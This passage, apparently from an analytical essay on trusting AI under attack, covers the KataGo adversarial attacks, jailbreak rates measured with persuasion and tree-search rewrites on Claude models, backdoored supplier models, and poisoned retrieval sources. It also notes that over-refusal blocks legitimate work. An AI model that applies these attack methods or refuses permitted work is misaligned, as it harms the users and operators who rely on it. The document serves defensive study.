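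The bound holds only if future inputs arise the same way past ones did, one use doesn't affect the next, the system stays the same, and somebody notices every failure. Attackers can break these conditions in several ways.

Attackers can choose an input they know will cause a failure and use it repeatedly. A flaw that affects one ordinary input in 100,000 has a 90 percent chance of causing no failure in 10,000 uses. But an attacker who has found the flaw may be able to exploit it at a thousand clinics that run the same model.

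Attackers can also wait before using a flaw they have found. Suppose an insurer lets a model approve claims of up to $500, and after a year without trouble raises the limit to $20,000. Someone who found a flaw in the first month, and expects the insurer to fix it after the first fraud, can steal forty times as much by waiting for the higher limit. The insurer raised the limit because of the clean record, so the record increased the attacker's reward.

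### Mixing ordinary and attacked inputs

Let $e_0$ be a system's error rate on ordinary inputs, $e_1$ its error rate on attacked ones, and $s$ the share of inputs that are attacks. The overall error rate is

$$(1-s)\,e_0+s\,e_1.$$

Suppose a system errs on 2 percent of ordinary inputs and 90 percent of attacked ones. Its overall error rate is about 2.9 percent if 1 percent of inputs are attacks, and 10.8 percent if 10 percent are. Attackers can therefore raise the error rate by attacking more often, even if the system stays the same.

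A system's past error rate depends on what share of its past uses were attacks. If that share was 0.1 percent, the error rate was 2.09 percent, compared with 2.00 percent without attacks. Over 10,000 uses, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 0.14 percentage points, which is more than this 0.09-point difference, so the weakness can't be detected from the record.

Only the attacked inputs in a record provide direct evidence about $e_1$. If 0.1 percent of inputs are attacks, 10,000 uses contain about ten. Even if the system handled all ten correctly, the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate under attack would be 26 percent. If nobody attacked, the record puts no limit on $e_1$, and the lack of errors is partly luck, as when a driver correctly identifies a barn because he happens to look at the only real one among painted fronts. On Durán's propensity view of reliability,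 the system was unreliable under attack even while nobody was attacking it.

### Failures that nobody records

A failure enters the record only if someone notices it. Let $d$ be the share of failures that people notice. A clean record then limits the rate of noticed failures, $dp$, so the bound on the true failure rate becomes

$$p\lesssim\frac{3}{dn}.$$

If people notice only one failure in ten ($d = 0.1$), 10,000 uses with no noticed failures support an upper limit of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, rather than 0.03 percent. In some jobs $d$ is close to zero. The bank in the previous section never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, so wrongful rejections can't appear in its record.

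Attackers lower $d$ further, because an attack that nobody notices can continue. A fraudster whose false claim gets through has no reason to report it, and the insurer records the claim as correctly approved.

One way to estimate $d$ is to cause failures deliberately and count how many the monitoring catches. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends something similar for backdoors. Because testers can't try every possible trigger, it proposes monitoring a system's performance while the system runs. Testers would use a simulated backdoor to make the model fail and see whether the monitor detects the failure. The estimate could still be too optimistic, since a real attacker may cause failures that are harder to detect.

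Public incident reports also miss failures. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writes that one jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew public attention, although 11 known jailbreaks already worked on the day of release. Hall's company, 0DIN, has a commercial interest in such findings, but this underreporting is plausible because people who test models do not have to publish every success.

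People may also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Whether that event belongs in the record depends on how failure is defined, and a developer that writes its own definition can make its record look better.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

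KataGo, a Go program, had about as good a record as an AI system can have. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. A player can capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

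An early version of KataGo beat ELF OpenGo, the program with the 20–0 record against professionals. By 2022 KataGo had learned from about 57 million games, mostly against itself. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 512 visits it was more than 600 rating points above the best human player. Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it since 2019. Nearly everyone who played it was trying to win, so its record came from competitive play rather than easy, cooperative use.

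Wang's team trained a second program, the adversary, by having it repeatedly play a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to the network's weights. It learned only to beat KataGo, not to play well in general.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules used gave KataGo no points for areas where the adversary still had stray stones. The adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

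The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which it plays far beyond human strength. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before the capture.

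The adversary plays Go badly. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Go ratings predict results using the same kind of formula as Arena's chatbot ratings. By the paper's figures, KataGo was rated more than 2,000 points above GnuGo, an older program that ranks above the adversary. Under that formula, the adversary should win fewer than one in 100,000 games against KataGo.

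The rating's prediction fails because it depends on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. But a novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. KataGo's rating summarises its results against past opponents, none of whom had searched for positions it misjudges.

The flaw also affected another Go program, and a person could exploit it without a computer. Without further training, the adversary won 5 of 142 games against a later version of ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the cyclic attack from game records and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable.

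### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, a new version using 32 search visits per move won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary. But Wang's team trained the adversary further, and it started winning again with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. In the first, KataGo's developers kept training it on cyclic positions. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the kind of neural network that KataGo and similar programs use, to find out whether the flaw came from that kind of network. The table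 gives the results of cyclic attacks. The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), an account of the same research.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
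| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

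The rise from 47 to 65 percent doesn't mean KataGo got worse during 2023, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences made attacks harder, but the developers' training on cyclic positions left an unrelated flaw. Another adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

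Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the cyclic weakness. A program that learns by playing copies of itself rarely meets an opponent that judges positions differently, so it can keep a mistaken rule through millions of games. If they are right, KataGo's enormous number of training games was weaker evidence than it looked, because nearly all of them tested it against the same kind of opponent.

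Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang's team acknowledge. But in some respects Go should favour the program under attack, because the attacker can only make legal moves and the program plays far better than any person.

### Earning trust in order to exploit it

KataGo's record misled people without anyone intending it to. In a reputation attack, an agent deliberately builds a good record and then exploits the resulting trust. A familiar setting is an online marketplace where buyers rate sellers. Suppose a seller honestly ships 400 items at $10 each and gets 400 good ratings. The failure-free bound puts the rate of bad sales at no more than 0.75 percent. The seller then offers phones at $900, takes payment for 40 and ships none. Good sales still make up 91 percent of the total, but the seller has taken $36,000 for the phones after only $4,000 of honest business.

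The bound fails because the seller decides when a failure happens. Weighting ratings by the size of the sale would help against this version, since small sales would no longer earn trust for large ones. But if buyers accept anyone with at least 95 percent good ratings, a seller can still cheat one buyer in twenty indefinitely. A seller who is exposed may also be able to open a new account.

The agent with the reputation may be one of an AI system's suppliers. A firm that has delivered sound models for years can deliver one with a backdoor, and that model will also have a good record until somebody uses the trigger. A website that a language model consults for facts can stay accurate until it is on a list of trusted sources, then publish false information. Filters that rank documents by how trustworthy their source is, like the second layer of Mohanty's defence, are vulnerable to this kind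 of attack.

### A new version needs its own record

Developers replace models every few months, and users tend to assume that a new version is at least as safe as the last. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested this for three Anthropic models. Attacks succeeded in 5.76 percent of attempts against Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent against Fable 5 and 8.19 percent against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 belong to different model lines, but the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 followed what looks like a minor update.

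These figures cover 7,826 harmful requests, with two attacks on each. Both attacks use another language model, altered so that it doesn't refuse, to rewrite the request. The persuasion attack rewrites it once, for example by appealing to authority. Tree search tries several versions and uses the replies to choose the most promising ones to develop further, for up to three steps. Five judge models then assessed each apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them found the reply harmful.

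| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, among those with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Tree search, among those with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

The last three rows separate refusal from robustness. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44 percent of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. When it did reply, tree search succeeded about as often as it did against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against tree search came mostly from declining to answer, while the differences under persuasion reflect real robustness.

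That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Each model replied to a different set of prompts, and Fable 5 may have replied to those it was least able to recognise as attacks. Refusal also protects someone who only wants to prevent harmful replies. Refusal matters more to a user who needs help with legitimate work, since a model that is quick to refuse may refuse some of that work too.

An earlier version of the study covered only Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and used a simple majority of three judges. One of these judges approved 99 to 100 percent of the cases it received, so it nearly decided the vote alone. Switching to five judges lowered the tree-search rate for Opus 4.8 from 11.5 to 8.5 percent, although the model had not changed. The ranking also depends partly on how many judges must agree to count a success. Fable 5 does best at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 does worse than Fable 5.1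 when one or two judges are enough. Nobody has checked the judgements by hand on a large scale.

A bigger problem is that Fable 5.1 faced a newer attacker model than the other two. Franco argues that a stronger attacker would have raised all the success rates, whereas tree search on child-safety requests succeeded only about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. This is some evidence that the change of attacker does not explain everything. But the persuasion attack relies on a single rewrite, so it may benefit more than tree search from an attacker that writes better. Franco is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size, and has not rerun the tests on Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

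The trend across earlier models would not have warned users of this result, because it suggested that Fable 5.1 would be safer than its predecessors. Hall counts 130 working jailbreaks against Opus 4.7, 91 against Opus 4.8 and 11 against Fable 5, though the Fable 5 test ended early. A version number also may not identify one fixed system. SecurityWeek says that Fable 5 passes requests in sensitive areas to Opus 4.8, so a change to the rule for passing them on could alter Fable 5's safety record even if Fable 5 itself stayed the same.

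### A record earned under attack

Some track records do include attacks. If capable people have tried for years to break a system and failed, that is much better evidence of reliability than years of ordinary use. Researchers have gained confidence in the adversarially trained image network of Madry and colleagues in this way. The National Academies also cite a US Defense Department directive that requires testing of autonomous weapons in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action".

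A count of attacks isn't enough to establish such a record. Franco also tried fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, in about 47,000 attempts on Fable 5. Only 17 (0.04 percent) succeeded. Tree search had a success rate more than a hundred times as high. A company could truthfully report that its model survived about 47,000 attacks even though most were of a kind the model already resisted.

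The failure-free bound can apply to attacks if it counts independent attackers rather than attempts. Suppose 30 skilled teams, working separately and trying different things, have all failed to break a system. If the next team is similar, its chance of success is at most about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Thirty thousand submissions from people copying the same published attack would not support such a claim.

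Nine rounds of attack and defence on KataGo show that a good record against known attackers can be misleading. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A separately trained adversary then won 81 percent of games against it at 512 visits, after training with less than 5 percent of the computation used for the defended program. The earlier adversaries were developed from one another, so their attacks had much in common.

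Anyone relying on a system's record under attack needs to know the attackers' goals, what access they had, and how much effort they spent, which measures of resilience are meant to capture. People trying to steal data, for example, will not necessarily find inputs that cause a wrong diagnosis. Human opponents of the Go program KataGo could see every move it made and play it as often as they liked, but most of them were trying to play good Go rather than looking for ways to make it fail.

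The attacks must also have targeted the version now in use, with the same filters and settings, and someone must have been able to find out if they succeeded. Attackers whom the developer pays to report flaws have a reason to disclose their successes, but those who profit from a flaw have a reason to hide it. A long silence from the second group could mean either that they failed or that they are still using the flaw.

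## Whether vulnerability to attack removes the justification for trust

Nearly every kind of AI system discussed so far has failed under deliberate attack. Philosophers who have considered the question mostly deny that this alone makes trust unjustified. If it did, people could hardly trust each other either, since a good liar can deceive most of us. These philosophers disagree about how much protection against error a user needs, and about which circumstances count when judging that protection.

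### Beliefs that could not easily have been wrong

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that trusting an AI system takes more than reliability. He uses "trust" to mean treating the system's output as sufficient for belief, without looking for further evidence.

Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14, and it happens to be 8:14. Their belief is justified, because clocks are usually right, but it is true only by luck, so they don't know the time. Or suppose a bus causes a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80 percent of the buses. The bus probably belonged to Blue Bus, but a court would not punish the company on that figure alone. Vandenburgh uses such cases to argue that people need knowledge before they stop inquiring and act. A system therefore deserves full trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

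He uses the safety condition, a common requirement in the theory of knowledge, to decide when users know something. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, that is, if it is true in all similar situations where the person would hold it. The belief about the clock is unsafe because a minute later the clock would still have shown 8:14, which would have been wrong. For someone who believes whatever a model outputs, the relevant situations are similar ones in which the model gives the same output.

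Vandenburgh judges how similar two situations are by how much of the world would have to differ between them, rather than by how many pixels differ. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, most pixels of the X-ray change, but the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of one from a patient who has Covid-19, the images are identical, but Vandenburgh counts the two patients' situations as far apart because so much else would have to differ. How close an attack is therefore depends on the model's surroundings, such as whether anybody is trying to break into the hospital's records.

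### Likely attacks and merely possible ones

Goldman described the best-known case of this kind in 1976. A man drives through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and believes that it is a barn. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but he doesn't know that it is a barn, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. A driver who sees a barn in an ordinary district does know that it is one, even though somebody could have built a fake there.

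Vandenburgh applies the same reasoning to adversarial examples. If altered inputs become common enough where a system is used, its users can't gain knowledge even from its outputs on unaltered inputs, because an altered input could easily have produced the same output. If attacks are possible but unlikely, users can still gain knowledge from the outputs. He compares this to ordinary deception. A zookeeper could disguise a mule as a zebra, and a witness could tell a convincing lie, but nobody concludes that eyesight and testimony never give knowledge. On this view, a model that can't withstand every attack can still give its users knowledge if its operators keep attackers away from it.

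He allows an exception where operators cannot secure the inputs and the adversaries are likely to be sophisticated. His examples are facial recognition and bot detection on social media. Anyone can post on social media, and both people evading facial recognition and those who run bots have reasons to keep improving their disguises.

The argument leaves open how likely an attack has to be to undermine knowledge. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility becomes relevant when its probability, given the model's output, passes some threshold, but he doesn't give a figure. For example, doctors using a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid could know that a patient has Covid if SARS is very rare in their hospital, but not if it is common there, even when the patient really has Covid. If 3 in 1,000 "healthy" results come from altered scans, doctors would still know that a patient with a correct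 "healthy" result is healthy under a threshold of 1 percent, but not under one of 0.1 percent.

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, likewise deny that vulnerability to attack alone rules out fluent, unreflective use of a system. Users often have background knowledge that exposes an odd error. Someone whose device reports a panda on a city street will doubt the device. But a driver is as likely to meet a stop sign as a right-of-way sign at a junction, so if a car misreads one as the other, the mistake won't seem odd. Naeem and Hauser propose making the environment safer through laws against altering road signs, which already protect human drivers. Legal protection probably works less well online, where the attacker may be anonymous or in another country.

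### Why trust cannot require robustness everywhere

Hornischer (2026) proves in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* that no useful classifier can keep its answer the same under every small change to every realistic input. A cautious user might demand this before trusting a system, but then could not trust any useful classifier.

Take a program that reads handwritten digits, and suppose its answer "2" is trustworthy only if it survives every change smaller than some fixed distance $\varepsilon$. Start with an image $s_1$ that the program reads as a 2, and change it little by little into a 3 through the images

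$$s_1,\,s_2,\,\dots,\,s_n,$$

each closer than $\varepsilon$ to the one before. The program reads $s_1$ as a 2, so it must also read $s_2$ as a 2, then $s_3$, and so on up to $s_n$, which shows a 3. A program that meets the standard must therefore answer "2" to every image or to none. The proof assumes that realistic images are connected, so that such a sequence always exists. Hornischer's main theorem drops this assumption but adds further requirements on trustworthy behaviour.

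The result no longer holds if the protected distance may vary from image to image. Hornischer considers that version too weak, and suggests a probabilistic notion of robustness as a promising start toward an intermediate one. Users can also accept a weaker guarantee. A program that declines to answer borderline cases could ensure that no small change turns a "2" directly into a "3", although an attacker might still push it into giving no answer.

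### What a reliabilist can reply

Vandenburgh criticizes computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's view that belief in a system's output is justified when the system is reliable. A reliabilist could agree that the driver among the fake barns lacks knowledge and still call his belief justified. Durán's framework can also accommodate attacks, because its indicators of reliability are provisional and reliability depends on context. Durán (2025) holds that an algorithm's reliability depends partly on how people use and maintain it, and Ferrario and colleagues assess a computational process within its social and technical setting. A hospital's control over who can access its scans could therefore help make the process reliable, even though that control is not part of the model.

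On this reading, both sides can accept a system that is seldom attacked and would reject one that attackers defeat most of the time. They may disagree about cases in between. If attackers corrupt one output in ten, a reliabilist could still call the system reliable for some purposes, but Vandenburgh would probably say that its users no longer gain knowledge from it.

The reliability required may also depend on what is at stake. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give the example of a woman who drives home on a Friday because she remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays. If a missed deposit would cost her a small fine, we may say that she knows the bank will be open. If it would be disastrous, we may want her to check the opening hours first. They apply this to a robot that maps radiation for police searching a suspected bomb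 laboratory, where the standard should be very high because an error could endanger many people. They add that all four of Durán and Formanek's sources of reliability are problematic under attack, and that securing reliability may take continuing robustness analysis.

### Rare but serious errors

Reliabilists have had to answer a related objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued in a 2020 lecture that one sufficiently bad error can remove our reason to call a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. The navigation software of the Ariane 5 rocket is a possible example. Its developers reused parts that had worked on Ariane 4. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its flight because its horizontal velocity was too large for the software's 16-bit number format.

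Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, accepts that this is a serious challenge but denies that one terrible error always settles the matter. The error may have been a random fault, which he calls epistemic bad luck. If the algorithm repeats it in an independent run under similar conditions, bad luck becomes a very unlikely explanation and users should treat the error as systematic. What they should do next depends on which indicator failed them:

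- An indicator may hold only under certain conditions. A face-recognition program designed for uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or the developers adapt the program.
- An indicator may be the wrong one. Users may keep relying on it only until a better one becomes available to them that undermines their belief.
- An indicator may be missing. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Here the relevant experts can debate the output, check her medical history, and override the earlier assessment of the program.

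Durán developed these conditions for errors that arise without an attacker, but we can work out how they would apply to attacks. An adversarial image normally fools the same network every time, so repeating the run would correctly show that the error is systematic. The test works less well on a defence that uses random numbers. If an attack on it succeeds one time in five, a single repeat will give the right answer 80 percent of the time, and the user may dismiss the first error as chance.

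Suspending trust requires users to notice that conditions have changed, and while a surgical mask is obvious, a change of a few percent per pixel is usually invisible. The rule about better indicators fits the history of adaptive attacks well, since a defence's score on a fixed test stopped being a good reason to rely on the defence once researchers published an attack that broke it. But on Durán's account, a user with no access to such a result remains justified even while an attacker is exploiting the weakness, which may be a fair judgement of the user's conduct but doesn't make the system safer.

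Durán's reply has a larger gap when an attacker causes the errors. Humphreys' errors are statistically insignificant by definition, and Durán tolerates ordinary errors as long as they are too rare to change the system's reliability. An attacker can make a rare error common by causing it repeatedly. Durán agrees that reliability should be readjusted as failures accumulate, so his account would eventually give the right answer, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide whether to trust the system before the attacks begin.

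### Errors that people would not make

Humphreys also imagined a man called Roger, who is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such mistake, we would doubt that he knew much about cubes. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) build on this example in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*. They call an error strange if it results from a change to the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong. In the standard example, researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99 percent confidence.

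Strange errors also occur without an attacker, and researchers have collected unaltered photographs that cause them in ordinary networks. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that counting errors is not enough. If a human expert is wrong 5 percent of the time, we can guess what the mistakes are like because we make similar ones ourselves, but we can't do this for a machine. A program that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses might mistake a brain tumour for meningitis, and we couldn't tell this from its error rate.

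Humphreys proposed a limit on how strange a reliable system's errors may be. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that nobody can be certain a system will stay within the limit, because testers see only a sample of possible inputs. Enforcing the limit could also mean choosing a less accurate system over a more accurate one.

Vandenburgh sees no need to treat strange errors separately. Mistaking a papier-mâché front for a barn would also look bizarre to anyone thinking about what the two are made of. He thinks such errors matter only in proportion to how likely people are to encounter them.

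The strangeness of a system's errors matters less in one respect when an attacker chooses them. Someone who wants a false answer to go unnoticed will choose a plausible one, such as a right-of-way sign at a junction. The panda example shows that a network can go badly wrong without warning, but real attacks may produce errors that look like ordinary human mistakes, and a limit on how strange errors can be would not stop those.

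### The system's answer as one reason among others

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether users should replace their own judgement with an AI system's answer or weigh the two together. The track-record argument favours replacement because, if the system is right more often than the user, any compromise between their opinions risks lowering the user's accuracy.

An example that Rathkopf and Heinrichs use for another purpose makes it possible to put numbers on this. An oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 judgements about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and an AI system in 990. Suppose their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and the chance that the system is then the one in the right is

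$$\frac{0.99\times0.05}{0.99\times0.05+0.01\times0.95}\approx0.84.$$

Anyone who must choose between the system's answer and the oncologist's should choose the system's. Suppose, though, that attackers alter some of the inputs, and that the system is wrong on 90 percent of those while the oncologist is unaffected. Once about 4.5 percent of inputs are attacked, the system is wrong as often as she is, and above that share she is the better guide when they disagree. Nobody could learn this from the system's record of 990 correct out of 1,000 if that record was collected when there were no attacks.

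Lange rejects full deference for other reasons. A system may lack evidence that the user has, its opacity and success can make it seem infallible, and users who always defer may lose the skill to check it. He proposes that users treat the output as a contributory reason and combine it with their own evidence. In practice, he thinks they should defer by default, but withhold or revisit this deference when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system probably did not consider.

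The last two circumstances seem the most useful against attacks, because altering a scan does not alter the patient's symptoms or a colleague's opinion. But a subtly altered scan still appears to belong to the validated domain, and evidence of recurring errors may come too late. Lange's rule also remains close to full deference for anyone who has no second source. Laypeople often have none, while specialists have more knowledge against which to check a false output. Naeem and Hauser therefore recommend that experts, rather than laypeople, use expert systems.

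### Which environment counts

Both the safety condition and reliabilism require us to decide which cases to include. Suppose a country has 100,000 real barns and 19 fake ones, and one district contains all the fakes and a single real barn. A driver who calls everything barn-shaped a barn is right more than 99.9 percent of the time across the country but only 5 percent of the time in that district. Durán reports that the philosopher Buijsman argues we need a method for choosing the range of cases to judge how reliable a process is.

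This choice can matter a great deal for a content filter on a public website. Suppose users submit 100,000 posts a day, of which 1,000 break the rules. The filter removes 95 percent of the forbidden posts and 1 percent of the permitted ones. Rule-breakers then learn to disguise their posts, and the filter catches only 20 percent of them.

| | Before disguises | After disguises |
|---|---|---|
| All posts judged correctly | 99.0% | 98.2% |
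| Published posts that are permitted | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Forbidden posts caught | 95% | 20% |

Overall accuracy has hardly changed, and a reader who assumes that a published post is permitted is still nearly always right. But the filter no longer does what the website installed it to do. So no single environment seems to be correct for every user. The relevant cases are those that matter to the decision a user is basing on the output. For the website's operators, these are mostly posts by people trying to get past the filter.

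### When trust attracts attacks

Vandenburgh's argument requires an estimate of how likely attacks are. This estimate should not be based on past experience alone, because the decision to trust a system can make attacks more or less likely.

Suppose an online shop uses a model to approve $100 refunds from customers' photographs. A fraudster can spend $9,000 to develop a way of fooling the model that works 90 percent of the time. While staff recheck 95 percent of requests and catch every false one they see, each attempt earns an average of $4.50, so the fraudster needs 2,000 attempts to recover the cost. The attack is barely worth attempting, and the shop sees almost no fraud. From this record, the shop concludes that the model is trustworthy and stops the checks. Each attempt now earns an average of $90, so the fraudster can recover the cost in 100 attempts.

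Someone deciding whether to rely more heavily on a system needs to know what share of its inputs will be attacks at the new level of reliance, but the record shows only the share at the current level. That the share changes with reliance is an inference from how incentives work, and the size of the effect will differ between uses. Vandenburgh's view can accommodate this effect, since he notes that people may change their behaviour once they know how an algorithm works. Hornischer gives the example of loan applicants who adjust their details to suit a bank's model. Both treat this as a change in the inputs a system receives, and the safety condition can account for such changes if users apply it to the situation their trust will create.

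The shop could remove its checks gradually and watch for fraud. But an attacker might wait until all the checks are gone, as with the insurance claims in the previous section, so even a careful trial may underestimate $s(r_2)$.

### A hospital tool and a public filter

If a program reads scans sent directly from a hospital's own scanner, an outsider would have to break into the hospital's network to alter one, and few people gain from a stranger's wrong diagnosis. If the program is accurate on that hospital's patients, Vandenburgh's condition could well be met even though researchers can easily fool the program in a laboratory. Lange also counts narrowly focused medical imaging systems among those that come closest to justifying deference, provided that they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question anomalous results.

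The protection comes from the closed inputs, so the case for trust depends partly on evidence about the hospital's security, and that evidence may be poor. Rathkopf and Heinrichs cite an argument by Finlayson and colleagues that medical AI is increasingly open to attack, partly because hospital infrastructure is hard to update. They also note that an outside company or research group usually develops the underlying model before a separate group adapts it for medicine. Closing the inputs does not remove a backdoor planted during that initial development, and ordinary scans could still activate it if they contain its trigger. The original case for trust would also no longer apply if the hospital began accepting scans uploaded by patients.

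The public filter has none of this protection. Anyone can submit a post, see whether it appears, change it and try again. The filter therefore falls within Vandenburgh's exception, and its operators need evidence that the model itself withstands people who adapt to it. Without that evidence, they can still use the filter to remove crude violations, while treating a "permitted" verdict on a suspicious account's post as only one reason to publish it.

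## How to define and measure adversarial resilience

Adversarial resilience is the ability to resist attacks, limit the damage of those that succeed, and recover. Each of the three needs its own measure. A low attack success rate is not enough for a filter that anyone can attack, because attacks that rarely succeed can still do great damage, and the weaknesses they exploit may stay open for months.

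Suppose an airline's AI agent answers customers' emails and can issue vouchers. Attackers spend 40 hours finding a message that gets them an undeserved $200 voucher, then use it 20 times a day. The airline notices after 10 days and needs 2 more to fix the fault. If $h$ is the harm per success, $r$ the number of successes per day, and $t_d$ and $t_r$ the days needed to detect and repair the fault, the total loss is

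$$h\,r\,(t_d+t_r)=200\times20\times(10+2)=\$48{,}000.$$

The 40 hours measure resistance, the $200 measures damage, and the 12 days measure recovery. Either capping vouchers at $50 or noticing the fraud after one day instead of ten would reduce the loss to $12,000. Making the agent twice as hard to fool would delay the fraud and might deter some attackers, but it would not reduce the loss once a determined attacker had succeeded.

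### Attacker effort in place of operating time

Engineers usually measure reliability over time. CSET quotes the definition used by NIST, the US standards agency, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. Elapsed time is a poor basis for measuring security, because it includes periods when nobody attacks.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring security by the effort attackers put in. Official security ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US government's "Orange Book", ranked systems by the safeguards their designers had included. Littlewood's team objected that a higher level doesn't guarantee fewer breaches. They wanted to measure how systems behave under attack, and found a precedent in nuclear reactors. Engineers may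 rate a reactor's protection system by its chance of failing each time it is needed, because the number of emergencies in a year doesn't show how well the protection system works.

Let $E$ be the effort that the next breach will take. The security function is the probability that the system survives an effort of $e$:

$$R(e)=\Pr(E>e).$$

In the simplest model, each extra hour of attack has the same chance of success no matter how many hours the attacker has already spent. The chance that the system survives $e$ hours of attack is then $R(e)=\exp(-\lambda e)$, and the average effort to a breach is $1/\lambda$ hours. A system that takes 50 hours to breach on average has a 67 percent chance of surviving a 20-hour attack.

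An owner also wants to know how many breaches to expect in a year, which depends on how much effort attackers will make. If a breach takes 200 hours on average and attackers spend 50 hours a year, the simple model predicts one breach every four years. If the system starts handling valuable payments and attackers spend 1,000 hours a year, the model predicts five breaches a year. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating effort to breach, which describes the system, separately from effort per year, which describes its surroundings.

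Effort is hard to define. Littlewood's team include money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. They also count what an attacker learns by practising on a different system, out of the owner's sight. Someone who bribes an employee spends money but hardly any time. Someone who plants a backdoor does nearly all the work before the system goes into use and needs almost no effort to trigger it later. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* lists education, skill, equipment, computing time, time online and working hours. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995), in *Towards operational measures of computer security*, ran two experiments to study the problems of measuring effort and reward.

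One kind of attack effort can't be converted into another at a fixed rate. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for ways past the safeguards of GPT-5.6. That is about 80 years of work for a single chip, but we can't calculate from it how many days a skilled person would need. A useful report therefore gives working hours, computing time, money and the attacker's skill separately, even if it also combines them into a price.

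Harm per success has a similar difficulty, because the attacker's reward and the owner's loss can be very different. A thief might sell a hospital's patient records for a few thousand dollars, while the theft costs the hospital millions. The reward helps predict how much effort attackers will put in, but the hospital needs to limit its loss.

### Success against a budget

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

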